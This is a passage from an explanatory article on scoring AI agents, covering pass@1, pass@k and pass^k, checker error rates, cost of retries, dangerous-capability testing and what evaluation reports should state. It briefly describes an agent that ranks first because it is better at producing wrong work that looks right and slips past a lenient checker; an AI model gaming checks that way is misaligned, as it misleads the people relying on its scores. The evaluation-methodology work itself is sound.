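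Hendrycks and colleagues found a clear case of this bias in APPS. GPT-Neo passed 12 of the 890 problems that had only two tests, but the researchers read the 12 programs and found that 8 were wrong. They considered the problem minor because false passes affected less than 1% of the two-test problems. But the false passes tripled GPT-Neo's score on those problems, from 0.4% to 1.3%. Only one of its six passes on problems with three tests was false.

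More tests make false passes rarer. A program that guesses at random between "YES" and "NO" passes two tests a quarter of the time, and ten tests about one time in a thousand. The EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval into HumanEval+ for this reason. According to Jadhav and colleagues, HumanEval+ has roughly 764 tests per problem, some of which the developers produced by mutation, or making small changes to existing test inputs.

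Writing enough tests is harder for a long task, where the result can be wrong in ways the developers never thought to check. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A checker that looks only at the places along the way may accept a driving route. *OSWorld 2.0* looked for such loopholes by reading attempts and having coding agents write adversarial tests. It also looked for the opposite error, such as a rigid check that rejects a correct answer over harmless formatting.

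Under strict scoring, false failures also increase with the number of checks. Suppose each check wrongly fails a correct result 1% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect agent would have a pass@1 of 92% on tasks with 8 checks and 76% on tasks with 27. Its partial score would be 99% in both cases, so this kind of error affects partial credit much less.

### How often checkers make mistakes

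ShellBench uses GPT-6.1 Sol to grade 90 of its 100 tasks, one criterion at a time. Koc and colleagues asked people to grade a sample of 290 of the model's decisions without seeing its verdicts, and got a usable human verdict on 278.

| GPT-6.1 Sol's verdict | Decisions | People agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 198 | 186 (94%) |
| Fail | 80 | 64 (80%) |

Overall agreement was 89.9%. The researchers didn't compare verdicts on whole attempts, where a single wrong decision can change the result. GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the 19 models in the study, so it graded its own work as well as the other models'.

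The grader is also inconsistent. EconoTimes reports that six of 40 unchanged submissions received both a pass and a fail when graded repeatedly. Averaging over many attempts reduces this randomness in pass@1, but does not correct a general tendency to be too strict or too lenient.

Some benchmarks also contain broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If correct work always failed on those tasks, even a perfect agent would have a pass@1 of about 70%. If a broken task accepted wrong answers instead, scores on it would be too high. So the share of broken tasks alone doesn't show whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low.

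Testers who know both error rates can correct the score:

true pass@1 = (measured pass@1 − f) / (1 − f − g)

For the weakest agent in the earlier example, (18.5% − 10%) / 0.85 gives the true 10%. In practice, testers must estimate f and g from a sample of attempts graded by people, and the rates may differ between agents.

Suppose the checker never rejects correct work. Agent X has a true pass@1 of 60%, and 5% of its wrong results pass, so it scores 62%. Agent Y has a true pass@1 of 55%, but it is better at producing work that looks right, and 20% of its wrong results pass, so it scores 64% and ranks first. Testers can detect the wrong ranking only by grading a sample of each agent's attempts by hand, since applying the same correction to every agent's score would leave the ranking unchanged.

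## Which measure suits which decision?

The right measure depends on what happens when an attempt fails. The failure may do damage, or the user may be able to discard the result and try again. Sometimes one failure ruins a whole series of jobs.

### Handing over a varied stream of tasks

Suppose a company gives an agent a stream of different tasks and uses whatever it delivers. Each success brings a gain G, and each failure causes a loss L, both compared with not using the agent. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected value of a task is

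p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L / (G + L). With a gain of 10, the break-even point depends on the loss:

| Loss from a failure | Success rate needed to break even | Average value per task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | +6 |
| 40 | 80% | 0 |
| 90 | 90% | −10 |

Pass@1 is the right input here because expected values add, so the expected total over many tasks depends only on the average of the success probabilities p_i.

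The benchmark must resemble the company's work, and its checker must be about as strict as the company. METR asked software maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes. According to the software company Tessl, the maintainers' merge rate was about 24% lower than the automated pass rate. A drop of that size would turn a score of 75% into about 57%. If each success gains 10 and each failure loses 20, the break-even point is 67%, so an agent that looked worth using based on its benchmark score would lose the company money.

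Pass@1 is suitable only if failures also cause losses of about the same size. Suppose an agent gains 10 for each success on 100 tasks. It loses 10 for each failure on the 80 routine tasks and 200 for each failure on the other 20, which are payments. An agent that fails only 20 routine tasks and one that fails only the 20 payments both have a pass@1 of 80%, but the first gains 600 overall and the second loses 3,200.

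If the company can tell in advance which tasks an agent will fail, it can withhold them and do better than it would expect from the average. If each failure loses 90, giving all ten tasks to agent B from the first section loses 300, but giving it only the six it always solves earns 60. Sorting doesn't help with agent A, which has the same 60% chance of success on every task. A company that can sort its tasks therefore needs a success rate for each type of task as well as the overall pass@1.

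### Trying until a checker accepts

Pass@k is more useful when a reliable checker can easily reject failures. For example, a mathematician can let an agent write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, until one is accepted. The rejected proofs waste only time and money. The mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question, because Lean checks only the proof.

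Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Large Language Monkeys*, an influential early study. They had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt each task in SWE-bench Lite 250 times. At least one attempt passed on 56% of tasks, whereas a single attempt passed on 15.9%. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

They also compared prices, running all three models in the same scaffold. The last column divides the total cost by the number of tasks solved.

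| Model (2024 prices) | Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

The cheap model won because the benchmark's own tests, which users normally lack, identified its correct patches. Even these tests gave inconsistent results on the same patch for 11.3% of the tasks.

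Brown and colleagues also tried mathematics problems for which they had no automatic checker. When they raised the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they had to choose one answer per problem, for example by taking the most common one, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

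Pass@k doesn't show when to stop trying. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, studied a policy that resets the task after each failure and stops at the first verified success or at a fixed limit. Suppose half the tasks have a 0.9 chance of success and half have a 0.1 chance, and each attempt costs $1. After one attempt at each, nine out of ten unsolved tasks are hard ones, so later successes cost more:

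| Attempt | Success rate on the tasks still unsolved | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $2.00 |
| 2 | 18% | $5.56 |
| 3 | 11% | $9.11 |

If every task had a 0.5 chance of success, each additional success would cost $2 however many attempts the policy allowed.

Huang found the same pattern in recorded attempts by OpenHands running GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks completed from 59.7% to 70.0%, and the average cost of a completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. But each additional success cost about $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. Someone who values a completed task at $5 should therefore allow two attempts.

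### When the checker accepts wrong answers

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a limit on what retrying can achieve. Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so only 69% of the accepted answers are right. In general, if the checker accepts a share f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is

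p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, with f = 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |

More attempts don't raise these figures. An agent with a 10% chance of success has a pass@50 of 99.5%, but a user who takes the first accepted answer gets a correct one only 69% of the time. A checker that rejects some correct answers does less harm, because the user can usually keep trying until it accepts a correct one.

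Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this with short programs. They used HumanEval's original tests as the checker and the much larger set in HumanEval+ to identify which accepted programs were right. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. A weak model can't catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if its accepted programs are right less often than the strong model's single attempts.

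Each correct program earned a reward of 1, and each wrong program that the checker accepted incurred a penalty between 0 and 8. Even with no penalty for making more attempts, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero.

The expected-value formula shows why. With a checker, a wrong answer causes a loss only if the checker accepts it, so an attempt is worth making if

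p × G > (1 − p) × f × L

With a gain of 10, a loss of 90 and f = 5%, the agent needs a 31% success rate to break even, compared with 90% without a checker. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, the first attempt has a 50% success rate and earns 2.75 on average. A second attempt at the tasks still unsolved has an 18% success rate and loses 1.89 on average, so it is better to stop after one attempt, even if running a second one is free.

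### Repeating one task unattended

Some jobs repeat without anyone checking each result. Suppose an agent updates a company's accounts every night, starting from the previous night's records, so one failure spoils the rest of the month. If the agent has a 99% chance of succeeding each night, it has a 74% chance of completing 30 nights without a failure. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need a nightly success rate of about 99.65%.

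Pass^k fits this kind of job much better than pass@1. A time horizon at a high success rate would also help, but the 80% horizon isn't strict enough, since a job at that horizon would still fail on about six nights in 30. For a single known job, the best evidence is repeated attempts at that job, because a benchmark's average may be far from the success rate on any one task.

If the failures don't affect one another and someone can repair each one later, the company can use the expected-value calculation again. A 99% success rate then means an average of 0.3 failures per month, and it matters little whether the agent gets through the whole month without a failure.

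Jarmak recommends pass^k for deciding whether to release a new version of an agent that works without supervision. The team would test the agent on five to ten tasks from its own finished work and repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or tools change. k should depend on how much damage one failed run would do, how much results vary in a pilot, and how much testing the team can do. A larger k makes it more likely that a checker's mistake blocks a good release.

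### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Developers also test whether an agent could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into a computer network. An attacker who can try many times may need only one success, so a low pass@1 is not much reassurance. Pass@k for a large k is closer to the risk, but measuring it takes many attempts. Suppose testers make 100 attempts and an attacker can make 1,000:

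| Success rate per attempt | Chance that testers see no success | Chance that the attacker succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 99% |
| 3% | 5% | Nearly 100% |

Testers who see no success in 100 attempts can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%.

Pass@k overstates the risk if failures have consequences for the attacker. If each failed attempt had a 10% chance of exposing the attacker, an agent with a 0.5% success rate would succeed before exposure about 5% of the time. The attacker also has to recognize a success, which is easy after breaking into a computer but may be hard when following instructions for a chemical process.

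A score of zero can also come from a faulty test. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is more often broken than too hard. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the checker rejected "96.12" when the correct answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the errors and used a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. In a test of dangerous capabilities, mistakes like these would make a model seem safer than it is. Anthropic recommends writing a solution for each task that passes the checker, which proves the task is possible.

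### Anthropic's advice and Brooker's objection

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends choosing the measure by how people will use the product. Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that must be consistent, such as customer service agents. It also recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since a support agent that identifies the problem but can't process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

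In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, is much more critical of pass@k, calling it "exponentially forgiving" because a large enough k makes almost anything look good. A 20-sided die that "passes" by landing on one chosen number has a pass@100 of 99.4%, although it passes on only 5% of rolls. Brooker also gives an ordinary die a pass@3 of 45% for rolling a six, but the correct figure is 42%. He argues that nine failures in ten attempts annoy people who use agents, however good the tenth attempt is.

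Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks with reliable checkers and no people involved, which covers much of what Anthropic means by tools where one success is enough. Brooker and Anthropic mainly disagree about how common such cases are. Brooker thinks researchers should rarely use pass@k and should justify it every time, while Bjarnason and colleagues suggest always reporting it alongside pass@1 and pass^k. Hariri and colleagues would replace pass@k with their Bayesian score for ranking models.

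Brooker is right that a pass@100 score alone is misleading for someone who will make one attempt. But pass@k is useful when attempts are easy to check. In the die example, a 5% chance per roll would be plenty if a computer could check each roll with almost no effort. Brooker's preference for pass^k on work with many steps is less convincing, because pass@1 already requires the whole chain of steps to produce the right result. Pass^k also requires repeated success on the same task.

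Anthropic's explanation describes pass@k as approaching 100% and pass^k as falling to 0% by ten attempts, but this doesn't hold for every agent. An agent with a 75% chance of success on every task does have a pass^10 of only 5.6%, but for agent B, pass@k and pass^k both stay at 60%.

### More tasks or more attempts?

Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between adding tasks and repeating the ones they have. If suitable tasks already exist and the aim is to predict performance on similar ones, one attempt at each of many tasks is best. For an agent with a pass@1 of 60% and a pass@2 of 70%, the average within-task variance, p_i(1 − p_i), is 0.10, and the variance of p_i between tasks is 0.14. One attempt at each of 400 tasks then gives pass@1 a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, while four attempts at each of 100 tasks give 4.1 points.

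New tasks cost money to write and check, however. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the best number of attempts per task:

R = √[(average p_i(1 − p_i) × cost of a new task) / (variance of p_i × cost of an attempt)]

Suppose a new task costs $500 and an attempt costs $20. For the agent above, R is about 4.2. With $50,000 to spend, the choices look like this:

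| Attempts per task | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 86 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 71 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 55 | 5.1 points |

The standard error changes little between 4 and 10 attempts, so testers don't need to know the costs exactly. Long agentic attempts are expensive, which favors fewer repeats.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much repetition could help when testing 16 models on 99 programming problems. For predicting scores on new problems, even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. They recommend a pilot with two or three attempts per problem, mainly to find out how much results vary. The models wrote each program in one response at a low temperature, so repetition may help more with agents.

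One attempt per task can give an accurate score without showing how stable it is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, suggest repeating only some tasks. With 880 tasks and a limit of 1,100 attempts, the model would attempt every task once and a random 220 a second time. Testers would then count the repeated tasks whose two results differ to estimate how much the score would change with more attempts. On a coding benchmark, this usually gave narrower confidence intervals than choosing the same number of attempts at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

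More tasks or attempts will not help much if the uncertainty comes from the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and scored the reliability of their rankings from 0 to 1. Rankings of model-scaffold pairs scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of models scored only 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Someone choosing a finished agent can therefore spend the budget on tasks, while someone comparing models should test each in several scaffolds. For a ranking that covers varied agentic work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

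### What a report of pass@1 should state

Readers need the following details to interpret a pass@1 score or compare it with another.

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model and scaffold, prompts, tools, temperature and reasoning effort |
| Limits | Maximum time, tokens, steps and money per attempt, and the machine's memory and processors |
| Tasks | Version of the benchmark, and any tasks left out, with reasons |
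| Attempts | Number per task, whether each started from a clean state, and any retries or selection by the scaffold |
| Failures | How the testers counted crashes, timeouts and missing results |
| Checker | What it checks, and how often it disagrees with people |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, and whether it applies to the same tasks or to new ones |
| Cost | Average money and time per attempt, including failed attempts |
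| Results by task | Number of attempts and passes for each task |

Bjarnason and colleagues note that papers too rarely state how many runs a pass@1 score comes from. The prompt also matters. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) used four scientific tasks and more than 18,000 trajectories, and found that the information they gave an agent affected its results more than its time limit or the size of its model.

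*ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives a good example of rules for attempts and failures. The testers give each task three attempts, each starting with a fresh environment and agent history. They may repeat an attempt only if an equipment fault spoiled it, and they record every repeat. Refusals and attempts that run out of budget count as failures. If a task stays unavailable, they treat the benchmark run as incomplete instead of dropping the task from the total.

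Per-task results are especially useful because readers can calculate other measures from them. With ten attempts per task, they can estimate pass@k and pass^k for k up to 10, or work out an expected value using their own gains and losses for each type of task.
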